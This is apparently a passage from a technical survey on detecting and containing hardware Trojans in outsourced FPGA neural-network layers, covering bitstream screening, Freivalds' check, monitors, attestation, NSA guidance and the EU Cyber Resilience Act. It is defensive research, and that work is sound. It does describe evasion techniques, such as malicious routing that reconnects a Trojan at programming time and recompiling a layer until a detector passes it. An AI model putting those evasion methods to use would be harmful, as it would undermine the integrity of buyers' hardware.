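Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner (2019), in *Proof-Carrying Hardware Versus the Stealthy Malicious LUT Hardware Trojan*, detected the malicious LUT trojan with a proof about the finished bitstream. The buyer extracts the logic from the same file that the chip will load, so the check detects a change made in the last step of the design process just as it would an earlier one. They point out that the check also protects honest suppliers by revealing when their tools are infected.

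Two years later, in *Malicious Routing* (2021), Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner evaded their own method with a Trojan that is in the bitstream but has no connection to the chip's inputs and outputs. Corrupted tools disconnect the Trojan when they route the design, and it is reconnected only while the chip is being programmed. An equivalence check misses the Trojan because, while disconnected, it does not affect what the circuit does. The Trojan needs no trigger because the reconnection activates it.

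Ahmed (2022), in *Hardware Trojans in Reconfigurable Computing*, presents a full process for designing and verifying circuits on Lattice iCE40 chips, but says neither this process nor conventional testing can prevent malicious routing. No method published since appears to prevent it either.

However, the attack requires something to change the connections after the integrator checks the file, and a supplier that only sends the file has no part in that step. If the integrator signs the checked file and programs its devices with its own tools, the Trojan should stay disconnected. A layer with access to the internal configuration port could perhaps reconnect itself, which is another reason to reject designs that use that port.

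The disconnected logic may also be visible in a recovered netlist. Design tools normally delete logic whose output goes nowhere, so a sizeable group of unconnected elements is suspicious. Looking for such groups is a plausible additional check that does not require a trusted design, although Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner do not say in their abstract whether they tried it.

According to the Information Sciences Institute's *BRACE* project description, FPGA vendors commonly build undisclosed functions into their chips, for purposes such as self-testing, and an attacker could use them as Trojans. Existing tools look for Trojans only in the design that the bitstream describes. BRACE aims to identify these hidden operating modes and prevent their use. Until a similar tool exists for the integrator's chip, the supplier should explain any bitstream settings that the open tools cannot interpret.

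### Screening raw files with machine learning

A trained classifier needs no source code, netlist or proof, so it is the only one of these approaches that a small firm could apply to a bare bitstream without help. *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues, 2026) presents BLADEI, a detector that runs on the processor of a PYNQ-Z1.

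BLADEI passes a 4,096-byte segment of the bitstream file to a small neural network, which searches for local patterns. It also summarises the file in 278 numbers, mainly how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. A classifier combines the two results and labels the file clean or malicious.

The researchers compiled 23 circuits from Trust-Hub, a public collection of Trojan benchmarks, many times with different placement and routing settings. This produced 1,383 bitstreams, some clean and some infected. They used 80% for training and 20% for testing. BLADEI caught 127 infected files and missed 7. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed Trojans and false alarms, was 0.91 out of 1.

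An earlier version did better on an easier task. *Real-time ML-based Defense Against Malicious Payload in Reconfigurable Embedded Systems* (Stahle-Smith, 2025) used 122 files from only two kinds of design, an encryption circuit and a serial port, and reported an F1 score of 0.97. The reported false alarm rate of 0.8% can't be the share of clean test files wrongly flagged, because one false alarm among fewer than 122 files would give a higher rate. It may be an average over the five classes of file.

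### Whether BLADEI recognises Trojans or designs

The 1,383 files come from 23 circuits, or about 60 files per circuit. Stahle-Smith and colleagues do not say that they kept all the variants of a circuit together in either the training set or the test set. With an ordinary random split, nearly every test file would have dozens of variants of the same circuit in the training set. The detector could then score well by recognising a particular infected encryption circuit from the training set, without learning anything about Trojans in general.

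BLADEI's own results give some reason to suspect that its test set is full of near-copies of training files. A much simpler method, which labels each file according to the most similar training files, had an F1 score of 0.89, almost as good as BLADEI's. Another part of BLADEI identified the type of design almost perfectly, so the bytes clearly reveal which circuit a file contains.

A better test would be to train the detector on 22 of the 23 circuits and evaluate it on the remaining one, repeating this for each circuit. This would show how well BLADEI handles designs absent from its training data, which is what an integrator faces with every new layer.

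The circuits in the collection also differ from a neural network layer. They include encryption, communication, processor, display and standard test circuits, but no CNN accelerators. A CNN layer may store its weights in the bitstream as the initial contents of block memory. FINN-Tro's photograph classifier uses 71% of the Zynq-7020's block memory, and those contents could take up about 11% of the file. Retraining the network would change the weights and shift the byte counts, even without a Trojan.

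The Trojan's own effect on the counts can be far smaller. The average file in the BLADEI tests is 3.86 megabytes. The truth tables for the 62 look-up tables of the spiking-network Trojan take up about 500 bytes, or 0.013% of that, and its wiring adds some more. Compiling the same clean design with different settings probably changes the counts more. The neural network part of BLADEI reads a 4,096-byte segment, only about 0.1% of the file, so it would usually miss the Trojan's bytes.

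### What an alarm would mean

Even if BLADEI's accuracy held for CNN layers, most of its alarms would be false, because infected files are presumably rare. Suppose one file in 1,000 is infected, and a detector catches 91% of infected files and wrongly flags 9% of clean ones. These two detection rates are chosen to be close to BLADEI's overall score. The table shows the results for 100,000 files.

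| | Infected | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 91 | 8,991 |
| Passed | 9 | 90,909 |

Of the 9,082 flagged files, 91 are infected, which is 1%. In general, if b is the share of files that are infected, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean files that it flags, the probability that a flagged file is infected is

d · b / (d · b + f · (1 − b))

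The paper does not report how many false alarms BLADEI raised, but its other figures allow an estimate. The test set was a fifth of the 1,383 files, or about 277, of which 134 were infected and about 143 were clean. An F1 score of 0.91 with 7 misses implies about 18 false alarms, or one for every eight clean files. At that rate, if one file in 1,000 were infected, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real.

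In the example, passing inspection reduces the estimated chance that a file is infected by only a factor of about ten, from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. That is modest reassurance about a supplier the integrator already trusts, and not enough for one it has reason to suspect. At the assumed false alarm rate of 9%, an integrator that buys five clean layers would also have a 38% chance of at least one false alarm, and would then have to decide whether to accuse an honest supplier.

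Speed matters less here than Stahle-Smith and colleagues suggest. BLADEI takes 16.4 seconds per file on the PYNQ-Z1 and spends about 15 of them calculating the summary numbers. The researchers propose a circuit that would do this calculation in about 46 milliseconds, but that figure is a design tool's estimate and they have not built the complete system. The faster circuit would help a device that loads new designs all the time, but an integrator needs to check each delivery only once and can do that on an office computer.

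BLADEI's code is public, so a dishonest supplier can also run the detector. Because it missed about 5% of the infected test files, a supplier could keep recompiling its layer with different settings until one version passes. Stahle-Smith and colleagues leave resistance to deliberate evasion for future work. A detector that the integrator trains privately, on clean and infected versions of its own kind of layer, would be harder to evade and would probably make fewer mistakes. However, a firm that can build this training set has most of the skills needed to build the layer itself.

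## Checking outsourced layers while the device runs

Because acceptance tests and bitstream inspection can both miss a Trojan, the integrator should also check the layer's results during normal use. These checks look for wrong values instead of hidden logic, so the integrator does not need to know what triggers the Trojan. They must take much less computation than the layer itself, because recomputing every value in software would make the supplier's circuit unnecessary.

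### Freivalds' check

In 1977 Rusins Freivalds described a way to check the product of two matrices with far less work than calculating it. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, applied the idea to neural networks. It suits convolutional layers because each output value is a weighted sum of input values plus a bias. For the whole layer,

y = Wx + b

where x is the input feature map written out as one long list, y is the output and b holds the biases. W is a table of weights with a row for each output value and a column for each input value. Most of its entries are zero, because each output depends on only a patch of the input.

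1. Before the device goes into use, its trusted part (the processor or the integrator's own logic) draws a secret random number for each output value. These numbers form the list r.
2. It calculates s = Wᵀr, which has one number for each input value, and the single number r·b. The weights do not change, so it does this only once.
3. For each image, the device sends x to the outsourced layer and receives y.
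4. The trusted part accepts y only if r·y = s·x + r·b.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, two outputs and no biases, and its outputs are x₁ + 2x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂. For the input (5, 1), the correct output is (7, 14). If r is (4, 9), then s is (4 + 27, 8 − 9) = (31, −1). The left side of the check is 28 + 126 = 154 and the right side is 155 − 1 = 154, so the device accepts the output. If a Trojan like FeSHI set the first output to zero, the left side would be 126. If one like SoWaF swapped the outputs, it would be 56 + 63 = 119. The device would reject both outputs because the right side would still be 154.

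The savings appear in larger layers. LeNet's second convolutional layer has 864 inputs and 1,024 outputs, and each output is the sum of 150 products, so the layer needs 153,600 multiplications. The check needs 1,024 for r·y and 864 for s·x, or 1,888, about 81 times fewer. The second layer of the CIFAR-10 classifier from the FINN-Tro experiments has more channels, so it takes about 29 million multiplications to compute and about 108,000 to check.

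### The chance of accepting a wrong answer

If the layer returns an output with an error e, the two sides of the check differ by r·e, so a wrong output passes only if r·e is zero.

If the device does the check modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p, and draws each number in r uniformly at random from 0 to p − 1, it accepts a wrong answer with probability 1/p. This holds whether the Trojan changed one output value or all of them. For any wrong output value, once the other numbers in r are fixed, exactly one of the p possible choices for that output's number makes the total zero. A correct answer always passes.

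Tramèr and Boneh use p = 2²⁴ − 3, about 16.8 million, but draw r from only about a million values, which limits the chance that a wrong result passes the check to about one in a million. Running the check twice with independent random numbers reduces that chance to about one in a trillion. For LeNet's layer, this doubles the work to 3,776 multiplications per image.

The device can use the same r for every image, as long as r stays secret. The chance of ever accepting a wrong answer grows at most in proportion to the number of checks. A camera that reads 20,000 number plates a day makes 73 million checks in ten years. Even if the layer were wrong every time, the chance of the camera accepting any of those answers would be at most about 1 in 15,000.

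The prime must be larger than the range of the layer's sums. With 8-bit weights and 8-bit inputs, the sums in LeNet's second convolutional layer stay within about 5 million of zero, so 2²⁴ − 3 is large enough. With the 24-bit feature maps of the *2L-3W* design, the prime would need about 40 bits. The device should also reject any output outside the possible range, because a Trojan could otherwise add the prime to a value without changing its remainder.

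### What the check requires

The check uses the trained weights as its reference. The integrator has these because it trained the network, so it doesn't need a clean version of the circuit. But the supplier's circuit has to meet some conditions, which the contract should state.

The formula holds only for the raw sums, before activation, rounding or pooling. If the supplier builds LeNet's second convolution and pooling step together, only 256 pooled values come back and the check cannot run. The supplier should therefore return all 1,024 raw sums and leave activation, rounding and pooling to the integrator. These steps need little computation. Tramèr and Boneh found that the non-linear steps take about 1.5% of the computing time in VGG-16 on a single processor thread.

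Some designs would need changes to expose the sums. Ahmed and colleagues describe FINN's standard unit as doing the multiplication, activation and thresholding together, so the raw sums never leave it. In a block of several layers, the data has to return to the trusted part after each convolution. This is easy on a single chip, but VGG-16 would transfer more than 50 megabytes per image, which would take at least 4 seconds over a 100-megabit-per-second link between two boards.

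Both r and s must stay secret from the supplier's circuit. In the small example, a Trojan that had obtained r = (4, 9) could return (16, 10) instead of (7, 14). The left side would be 64 + 90 = 154, so the device would accept the wrong answer. Each device should draw its own r after the supplier has delivered the layer, and keep r and s in memory that the supplier's circuit cannot read. A layer with unrestricted access to main memory could defeat the check.

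Such a layer could also change its output after the check. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), which includes a version of Freivalds' check for graphics processors, deals with this by fixing the inputs and the claimed result before the trusted module draws the random numbers. An AIoT device could copy the output into its own memory before checking it, and use only that copy.

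Under these conditions, the check detects FeSHI, SoWaF and any counter that corrupts the layer's sums, on the first image affected. It does not detect a circuit that leaks data or disturbs neighbouring circuits without changing the sums, or a backdoor in the trained weights, because in these cases the layer computes what the integrator specified.

### Whether anyone has built it on a small FPGA

No published design appears to run Freivalds' check on a small FPGA. Tramèr and Boneh ran the trusted part in a protected area of an Intel desktop processor and the untrusted part on an Nvidia graphics card. This raised throughput 6- to 20-fold over running the whole network in the protected area. The check is optional in the 2026 design for graphics processors, and every configuration in that design's evaluation ran without it.

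At one multiplication per clock cycle and 100 MHz, the double check on LeNet's layer would take an estimated 38 microseconds or so on a Zynq-7020, about 0.6% of the 6 milliseconds that a clean LeNet needs per image. A small circuit at the layer boundary could also multiply each value as it passes, adding almost no delay. Getting a supplier to expose the raw sums would probably be harder.

*CheckNet* (2019) checks a whole inference on an untrusted device. It summarises the input with one function and the output with another, chosen so that the two summaries roughly match if the device ran the network on that input. It also makes the network output several interleaved sets of results that can be checked against one another. This method is better suited to a device that runs the whole network than to a single middle layer built by a supplier, and requiring only a rough match could let a Trojan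 make larger changes undetected than an exact match would.

### Ordinary checksums

Engineers have long used checksums to catch accidental errors in matrix calculations. These methods add up rows and columns and compare the totals with predicted ones. Malik, Suvizi and colleagues (2026) review them in *Emulated Integrity Replica* and say nobody has yet integrated them with FPGA accelerators in a way that covers all faults.

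A checksum that adds up the values is Freivalds' check with every number in r set to 1, so its r is public. A Trojan could add 10 to one output and subtract 10 from another without changing the total. SoWaF only reorders the values, so it would pass without adjustment if the checksum covers the whole feature map. Some versions also tolerate small mismatches to save work, which is sensible for random faults but helps an attacker. Using random secret numbers for r removes these weaknesses and adds little computation.

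### Recomputing a sample

If the raw sums are not available, the device's processor can use the integrator's reference model to recompute the whole outsourced block in software, including convolution, activation and pooling, for a random sample of images. It then compares the results with the FPGA's output.

Rechecking only some images leaves wrong outputs on the rest undetected. If the device rechecks 1% of images, a Trojan causes 99 undetected wrong outputs on average before the device detects one. For a Trojan that fires on one image in a million in the number-plate camera, detection would take about 14 years. An attacker who can set off the trigger deliberately and needs it to work only once has a 99% chance of avoiding the check. The device should choose which images to recheck only after it has received the layer's output, so that the circuit cannot return correct outputs for just those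 images.

Malik and colleagues built a system that recomputes selected results, though they designed it for accidental faults such as bits flipped by radiation. It runs in the processor's idle time on chips like the Zynq-7020. A fast C or C++ version of the accelerator recomputes the results at chosen points. If they differ, a slower, more exact model computes the correct state of the circuit and restores it.

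The system detected at least 95% of faults while checking the 30% of neurons that mattered most. It needed no extra FPGA logic, whereas a full second copy of the accelerator increased the number of look-up tables and flip-flops by 2 to 2.25 times and raised average power from 2.98 to 5.79 watts.

An integrator could copy the method of Malik and colleagues but would need to check different layers. They concentrate on the fully connected layers near the end because they found that random faults in convolutional layers rarely change the answer. An integrator that outsources the middle layers needs to check the convolutions most. The recovery step would not help, because it uses a model generated from the accelerator's source code. A buyer of a bitstream does not have that code, and if the code contained the Trojan, the model would too.

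### Comparing two suppliers

The integrator can also buy the same layer from two firms, run both circuits and compare their outputs. *Dynamic FPGA Detection and Protection of Hardware Trojan* (Alanwar, Aboelnaga et al., 2016) proposes several such arrangements for designs with no trusted version. In the strongest, three or more versions from different vendors run at once and a circuit picks the majority answer. Another, which uses fewer resources, compares short checksums of the outputs. A third switches at random between versions, which reduces the number of errors but does not detect them.

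An integrator needs only two versions of a layer to identify the faulty one, because its reference model can settle any disagreement. Both contracts have to specify the same number format. The integrator should compare the full outputs, or use secret random numbers as in Freivalds' check, because the checksums in the paper follow a public formula, and a Trojan designer who knows it can choose errors that leave the checksum unchanged.

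Comparing two suppliers' versions of a layer fails if both contain the same Trojan, which could happen if the suppliers use the same subcontractor or the same corrupted copy of FINN. Limited chip space and money are more common obstacles. Even LeNet can fill most of a Zynq-7020, so a second copy of a large layer often will not fit, and the integrator would also pay for the design work twice.

### Protecting only the most sensitive parts

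Duplicating everything is expensive, so researchers have looked for the parts where protection matters most. Sun, Halak and Kazmierski, in *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerators*, tested three networks designed for small devices (MobileNet V2, ShuffleNet V2 and GhostNet) on photographs of traffic signs. Their Trojans had a trigger hidden in a feature value and one of three payloads:

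- switching a multiplier from high to low precision
- letting an activation unit return values outside its normal range of 0 to 6
- making a pooling unit return the smallest value instead of the largest

Each attack targeted one processing element (a small, repeated calculating unit) at a time. The targets included the last pooling-type unit, which picks the class with the highest score.

| Part attacked | Share of images misclassified |
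|---|---|
| None | 4% to 9% |
| Convolution, normalisation or fully connected layers | 4% to 14% |
| Pooling | 8% to 35% |
| Activation | 68% to 91% |
| Final choice of class | 100% |

Their first defence makes three copies of each sensitive element and takes a majority vote. It increased the chip area by 6% to 10% and kept errors between 9% and 14% during an attack. They report that protecting every element would add 99% to the area, although three full copies should add about 200%.

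Their second defence adds only a few spare elements, which repeat the work of one sensitive element after another. If the results differ, a backup replaces the suspect element. This increased the area by 0.2% to 0.4%, and errors during an attack were between 5% and 14%. Checking every element once took 52 to 148 clock cycles, or at most about 1.5 microseconds at 100 MHz. These figures apply to a payload that stays active. If a payload changed only one calculation in the largest design, the spares would be checking the affected element at that moment in about 1 case in 144, so they would usually miss the change.

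The results do not transfer directly to outsourced layers. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker acts after the design stage, such as during chip manufacture, and can change only one element. They exclude dishonest design firms and advise using only trustworthy ones. A supplier that designs the whole layer could put the same Trojan in all three copies, or in the voting circuit. The integrator would have to build the copies and the voter itself, and even then they would not stop Trojans that leak data. The small effects in convolutional layers also do not show that those layers are safe, because the payload only reduced the precision of some multiplications. FeSHI does far more damage by erasing most of a layer.

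*Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes similar selective protection against accidental errors, in which designers inject faults into each layer and triplicate only the most sensitive ones.

The study is most useful for deciding which parts the integrator should build itself. The sensitive activation and pooling units are small and simple, and an integrator that uses Freivalds' check has to build them anyway. The check then covers the multiplications, which make up most of the circuit.

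### Range and distribution monitors

A monitor can check each inference by comparing summary statistics with their normal ranges. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a monitor built on a PYNQ-Z2 board, which has the same Zynq-7020 chip as the PYNQ-Z1. It uses eight statistics, including the average of the input, the share of zeros after the first convolutional layer, the largest value in the first fully connected layer and the network's confidence in its answer. The monitor stores the normal range of each statistic for each class and flags an image if any statistic falls outside the range for the predicted class.

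The monitor uses 3,733 look-up tables, or 7% of the chip, and produces its decision in two clock cycles. These figures exclude calculating its eight inputs, which the prototype does on the processor.

Sateesan and Dushku learned the ranges from 50,000 clean inferences, which an integrator could run on its reference model instead of a clean chip. They then flipped random bits in the weights of a photograph classifier. Eight of the 18 damaged versions with 32-bit weights kept their original accuracy, and the monitor flagged about 1% of their images, the same as for the undamaged network. The other ten lost 50 to 74 percentage points of accuracy, and the monitor flagged 66.5% to 100% of their images.

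To limit false alarms, the device raises an alarm only if the monitor flags two of the last three images. Even so, a camera that processes 20,000 images a day would have several false alarms a day. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that requiring four of the last six images to be flagged would cause one false alarm per 9.2 million images, or about one every 15 months for that camera. This stricter rule would still detect the least obvious damaging fault within twelve images 93.6% of the time.

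These rules work for damage that persists, but FeSHI and SoWaF affect only occasional images. Suppose a Trojan fires on 0.5% of images and the monitor flags every one, on top of its usual 1% of false flags. Sateesan and Dushku's formula implies that the two-in-three rule would raise alarms only about twice as often as with a clean layer. The monitor also did poorly on single unusual images, flagging 13.6% of those from an unfamiliar dataset, and 1.3% and 16.1% of those altered by two standard methods to fool the network.

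They did not test Trojans, and they exclude faults in the arithmetic circuits from their threat model. An integrator could move the monitor to the outsourced layer's boundary, where it might work better against FeSHI. Raw sums are rarely zero, so counting zeros would reveal a payload that erases most of the layer. It would not reveal SoWaF, which leaves such statistics unchanged. The supplier also knows the normal ranges from its validation samples and could choose a payload that stays within them.

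### Detecting Trojans from power use

Other methods measure the chip's power use and look for signs of an extra circuit. Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2026), in *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, trained a neural network on measurements from Trojan-free circuits to predict the next reading from the previous 50. A Trojan should make the readings harder to predict, even while dormant. The researchers used an encryption circuit and a serial port on FPGA boards, with Trojans that took up 0.29% to 4.46% of the original circuit.

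In tests that added artificial noise to clean measurements, the method reliably detected changes of at least 3% of peak power but became unreliable for smaller ones. The FINN-Tro Trojans changed total power by about half a percent at most. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the method would probably miss Trojans with such a small effect.

The method also needs measurements from a Trojan-free circuit and a smaller labelled set that includes measurements from infected circuits. *PATCH-FFT* (2026) needs Trojan-free chips only for training, then tests a device with a single measurement. Its data also come from encryption circuits, and each benchmark used only one FPGA, so the results do not show how well it handles differences between chips.

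An integrator without a Trojan-free version of the layer could record the delivered layer's power use during acceptance tests in which every output was correct, then look for later changes. This baseline would include any dormant Trojan, so the method could at best detect when the payload activates. Small changes would also be harder to recognise because a neural network's power use varies with the image. Freivalds' check finds wrong values directly, so power measurements are useful mainly for detecting circuits that misbehave without changing the output.

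### Hardware attestation

Attestation lets a device prove to a trusted computer which design it is running. In *T-Edge* (2024), the device sends a signed report containing a hash, a short code computed from the FPGA bitstream that changes if the bitstream changes. *T-Edge* demonstrates this against a tampered bitstream that secretly copies the images an accelerator processes. A remote user can recognise the tampered bitstream because its hash doesn't match the expected one.

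Attestation checks the hash of the file on the device against the hash of the approved file. Like a valid signature, a matching hash does not rule out a Trojan that the supplier put in the approved file. Attestation is still useful after acceptance testing because it can show that devices in the field run the file the integrator tested, not a later substitute.

In *Run-time Self Attestation of FPGA Based IoT Devices*, Usama, Aman and Sikdar check a circuit's behaviour instead of its file. Their system, built on a Zynq-7000 chip, reserves a protected region of the FPGA for the checking circuit. A trusted computer sends a starting state and a series of inputs. The checking circuit runs them on the main design and reports which states the design went through, which control signals it produced and how long each step took.

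The trusted computer has to know the correct states, signals and times in advance, which a buyer could work out from source code but not from a bitstream alone. Usama and colleagues also assume that the device starts with a clean design, so they address later tampering rather than a dishonest supplier. An infected circuit would still respond correctly to a challenge that does not include the trigger.

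### Responding to an alarm

A check is useful only if the device can respond sensibly when a layer fails it. The response should depend partly on how reliable the alarm is. A correct layer fails Freivalds' check only if a random fault occurs, but a range monitor regularly flags clean images. The device should therefore confirm a monitor's alarm, for example by recomputing the result for that image in software, before it takes any drastic step.

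Running the same input through the layer again can help distinguish random faults from Trojans. A bit flipped by radiation during the calculation will probably not recur. An error from FeSHI will recur, but a Trojan triggered by a counter may no longer be active, so a correct second result does not rule out a Trojan. The device should save the input, the wrong output and the number of images since the last restart, and send them to the integrator if it has a connection.

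The table gives rough delays for a Zynq-7020. The software times are based on an assumed four clock cycles per multiply-add on its 650 MHz processor. The loading time is based on an assumed configuration speed of 100 megabytes per second and a region that takes up half of a 4-megabyte bitstream.

| Response | Added delay | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute LeNet's second convolutional layer in software | About 1 millisecond | Practical only for small layers |
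| Recompute all the middle layers of a CNN the size of the CIFAR-10 classifier, with 8-bit weights | About 0.4 seconds | Far slower than the FPGA |
| Load another design into the region | About 20 milliseconds, plus the time to process the image again | Needs a second design |
| Stop | Almost none | The device no longer does its job |

Recomputing the layer in software is the best first response because it gives a correct answer for that image. The delay matters little if alarms are rare. If the layer fails on every image, a camera with a CNN of that size would drop to two or three images a second, which may be enough for a doorbell but not for a vehicle.

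Loading another design is a better solution for repeated failures. Alanwar and colleagues count each version's errors and replace a version only when its count passes a threshold, since a first mismatch may come from an ordinary bug. In their tests, replacing a core took about 8% of the time it took to program the whole chip. The new design should come from a different supplier or be a slower version that the integrator generated itself.

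Some devices, such as a machine that uses a camera to detect people nearby, have to stop when their results can't be trusted. Sateesan and Dushku send their alarm to the processor as an interrupt and, through a separate pin, to an external safety controller, which can act even if the processor's software has failed. But anyone who can set off the trigger can then stop the machine. The integrator should therefore install the fallback design before the device ships and stop the machine only if the fallback also fails.

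## Official guidance and law on third-party FPGA designs

Many defences against a malicious layer work only if the supplier cooperates. Freivalds' check, for example, needs the raw sums from each convolution, and inspection needs an unencrypted file. An integrator can write these requirements into the purchase contract, and official guidance supports some of them. The most detailed guidance on FPGAs comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which writes for military programs. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to far more products but is less specific about hardware. Neither deals specifically with neural networks.

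### The NSA's three levels of assurance

The NSA publishes its FPGA reports as part of the Joint Federated Assurance Center, through which US defence organisations help military programs check hardware and software. Under *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), which introduces the series, a program chooses a level of assurance based on how much harm the country would suffer if the whole system failed. Higher levels require defending against more capable attackers.

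| Level | If the system fails | Attacker's access | Attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government loses some capability, but essential military operations continue | One available point | Public technology and a small investment |
| 2 | The consequences are grave, and essential operations may suffer | One difficult point or several available ones | A large team with varied skills |
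| 3 | The consequences are extremely grave and may threaten the government's existence | Several difficult points | The backing of a whole nation |

A camera that reads number plates at the gate of a military base would probably be at level 1, since guards could read the plates themselves if it failed. A doorbell would be below level 1, where the guidance does not apply, although the NSA suggests that developers of such systems consider suitable level 1 measures.

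The program then sets a level for each component. A minor component can have a lower level than the system unless it has a trusted or unfiltered connection to a more important component. By this rule, a supplier's layer with direct access to main memory would need the same level as the software that shares that memory.

The NSA's guide for level 1 FPGAs, *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), describes the attacker in more detail. It counts a foreign-owned company in the supply chain as a single point of access and defines a small investment as less than six person-years of work. The attacker must also be able to control when or where the attack takes effect. HAMLOCK would probably qualify, because an attacker can trigger it with a small square. FeSHI fits less well, because its designer cannot choose when it fires. Attacks that are hard to target count only at level 3, so a level 1 program could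 arguably leave out FeSHI.

The NSA's recommendations apply to US military programs, including their subcontractors, and are optional for commercial makers. The NSA says it did not write them for suppliers that want to advertise compliance, and that programs must verify a supplier's work themselves because the supplier's own assurances are not enough.

### Threats to an outsourced layer

Four of the threats in the level 1 guide are especially relevant to an outsourced layer.

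| Threat | What could happen | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised third-party soft IP | The supplier's layer contains a Trojan | Accept only readable source code and examine it |
| Compromised design cycle | An employee or network intruder alters the integrator's own design or tests | Version control, peer review, separate design and test teams |
| Swapped configuration file | Someone replaces the bitstream on the device | Authenticate the file every time it loads, and disable test pins |
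| Modified design software | The integrator's copy of the design tool adds a Trojan | Compare the tool's hash with the vendor's, and block automatic updates |

A program can deal with the second threat by using only staff with a Secret clearance in a suitably secure environment. Commercial firms rarely have that option, so they would need the full list of measures, which includes rebuilding the bitstream on a second computer and checking that it is equivalent to the source code.

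At level 1, the measures against modified design software cover a tampered copy of the tool but not a vendor employee who alters the official version, which is a level 2 threat. FINN-Tro could be a level 1 or level 2 threat, depending on whether the attacker changed only the integrator's copy of FINN or changed it at its source. The NSA also advises programs to review any script that generates hardware code, which would mean reading a lot of code for an integrator using FINN.

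According to the NSA, the mechanisms for changing part of an FPGA's design generally do not authenticate files as well as the main loading process does. An integrator that loads a supplier's layer as a partial bitstream should therefore test whether the device rejects an altered partial bitstream, even if it already rejects an altered full one.

### Reviewing third-party IP

At level 1, a program handles a purchased design in six steps.

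1. It buys from a vendor or distributor that the Department of Defense has authorised.
2. It accepts only source code that people can read, without obfuscation (deliberate scrambling).
3. It calculates a hash of the delivery, including any installation scripts, and compares it with the hash that the vendor signed.
4. It immediately puts the code and hash into version control, and checks the hash again at later stages.
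5. It examines the code for malicious functions.
6. It documents the results.

The NSA has published a separate report on the fifth step for each level. According to Roza's notice on a Cloud Security Alliance forum, *NSA DoD Microelectronics*, the level 1 report describes a design review sufficient to decide whether a design is suitable for a level 1 system. Anyone requesting or doing the review must make sure they have the legal rights to do it.

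The program must carry out or oversee the review itself, and a review that the vendor commissioned from another firm does not count. It can accept another military program's review if that review met the same standard, the documentation is complete and the hash still matches. Any change to the design, even from version X.0 to X.1, requires a new review. This would help against a vendor that supplies a clean layer for evaluation and adds a Trojan in a later update.

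One weakness of source review for neural networks is that a reviewer could not tell by eye if someone had changed a few of a layer's weights, which appear in the code as a long table of numbers. But an integrator that trained the network can compare the table with the weights it sent to the supplier.

The NSA also tells programs to reject any function in their own designs that they cannot trace to an approved requirement. An integrator could apply the same rule to a supplier's layer. A counter that keeps counting from one image to the next, or a comparison with an unusual value such as 1,833, would then need an explanation.

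### Designs delivered only as a bitstream

The NSA's review process does not cover a design that arrives only as a bitstream. A program that follows the level 1 guide would have to refuse such a design, because the guide allows only source code.

A supplier's bitstream also fits none of the NSA guide's definitions. Soft IP is a design in a hardware description language, which can be ordinary code or a netlist, encrypted or not. Hard IP is a physical layout, which on an FPGA means circuits the chip maker built into the silicon. The guide defines a bitstream as a "configuration file" and treats it as something the program's own team produces. The guide for the highest level, the NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), also lists the threat as compromised "soft" IP, so it gives stricter programs no procedure for bitstreams either.

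Even a netlist, which counts as soft IP, fails the source-code rule. However, the peer-review rules allow black-box parts in a program's design if the program identifies, justifies and approves them. This might permit an exception, but the reviewer still could not check what is inside those parts.

The NSA's advice on single-board computers is the closest guidance for cases where a supplier delivers a whole board. Under this advice, the program checks that the FPGA is genuine, examines the board's wiring and makes sure the device authenticates its configuration file. None of these checks would show whether a neural network layer computes the right values.

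The NSA's meaning of "hard IP" also differs from the two that researchers use, so a contract should avoid the term and name the file formats the integrator expects.

### Newer NSA reports

In January 2025 the NSA published *Field Programmable Gate Array Security Guidance*. Roza (2025), in *DoD Microelectronics*, says it discusses the security features in commercial FPGAs, the trade-offs of each, and the NSA's recommendations. It also covers security processes for devices already in the field. The guidance can help with choosing a chip and protecting its bitstream from tampering, but not with finding a Trojan the supplier inserted.

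The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* web page, which lists the whole series, includes two August 2026 reports on custom chips. According to the chip company Rambus, the reports deal with risks in a commercial supply chain that includes third-party IP and design tools. The NSA is extending its approach to more kinds of chip but has not published a process for designs that the buyer cannot read.

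### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, has been in force since December 2024. It covers hardware and software products on the EU market, so it can apply to firms outside the EU, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers must assess each product's cybersecurity risks and meet the Act's requirements in proportion to those risks.

A manufacturer that uses other firms' components must exercise due diligence so that those components do not compromise the finished product. According to the compliance website Sorena's summary of answers the European Commission published in January 2026, components do not need a CE marking, the label that shows a product meets EU rules. The right depth of testing depends on the component's role and risk, and there is no mandatory checklist. Reading plates is a number-plate camera's main job, so its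 manufacturer would find it hard to justify light testing of an outsourced layer.

The Act sets stricter assessment procedures for "important" products. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) places FPGAs with security-related functions in class I of these products. These FPGAs have features such as encryption, authentication or secure key storage that help protect something beyond the chip itself, for example through secure boot. The Zynq-7020 may qualify because it can authenticate its boot software.

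The core function of the whole product determines whether it is an important product, so containing such a chip is not enough. However, biometric readers that control access are themselves in class I, so a door panel that recognises faces would probably face the stricter procedure. The FPGA category covers integrated circuits but not a supplier's bitstream, so the integrator cannot count on the stricter procedure to check the supplier's work.

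Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available for a vulnerability, or within one month for a severe incident

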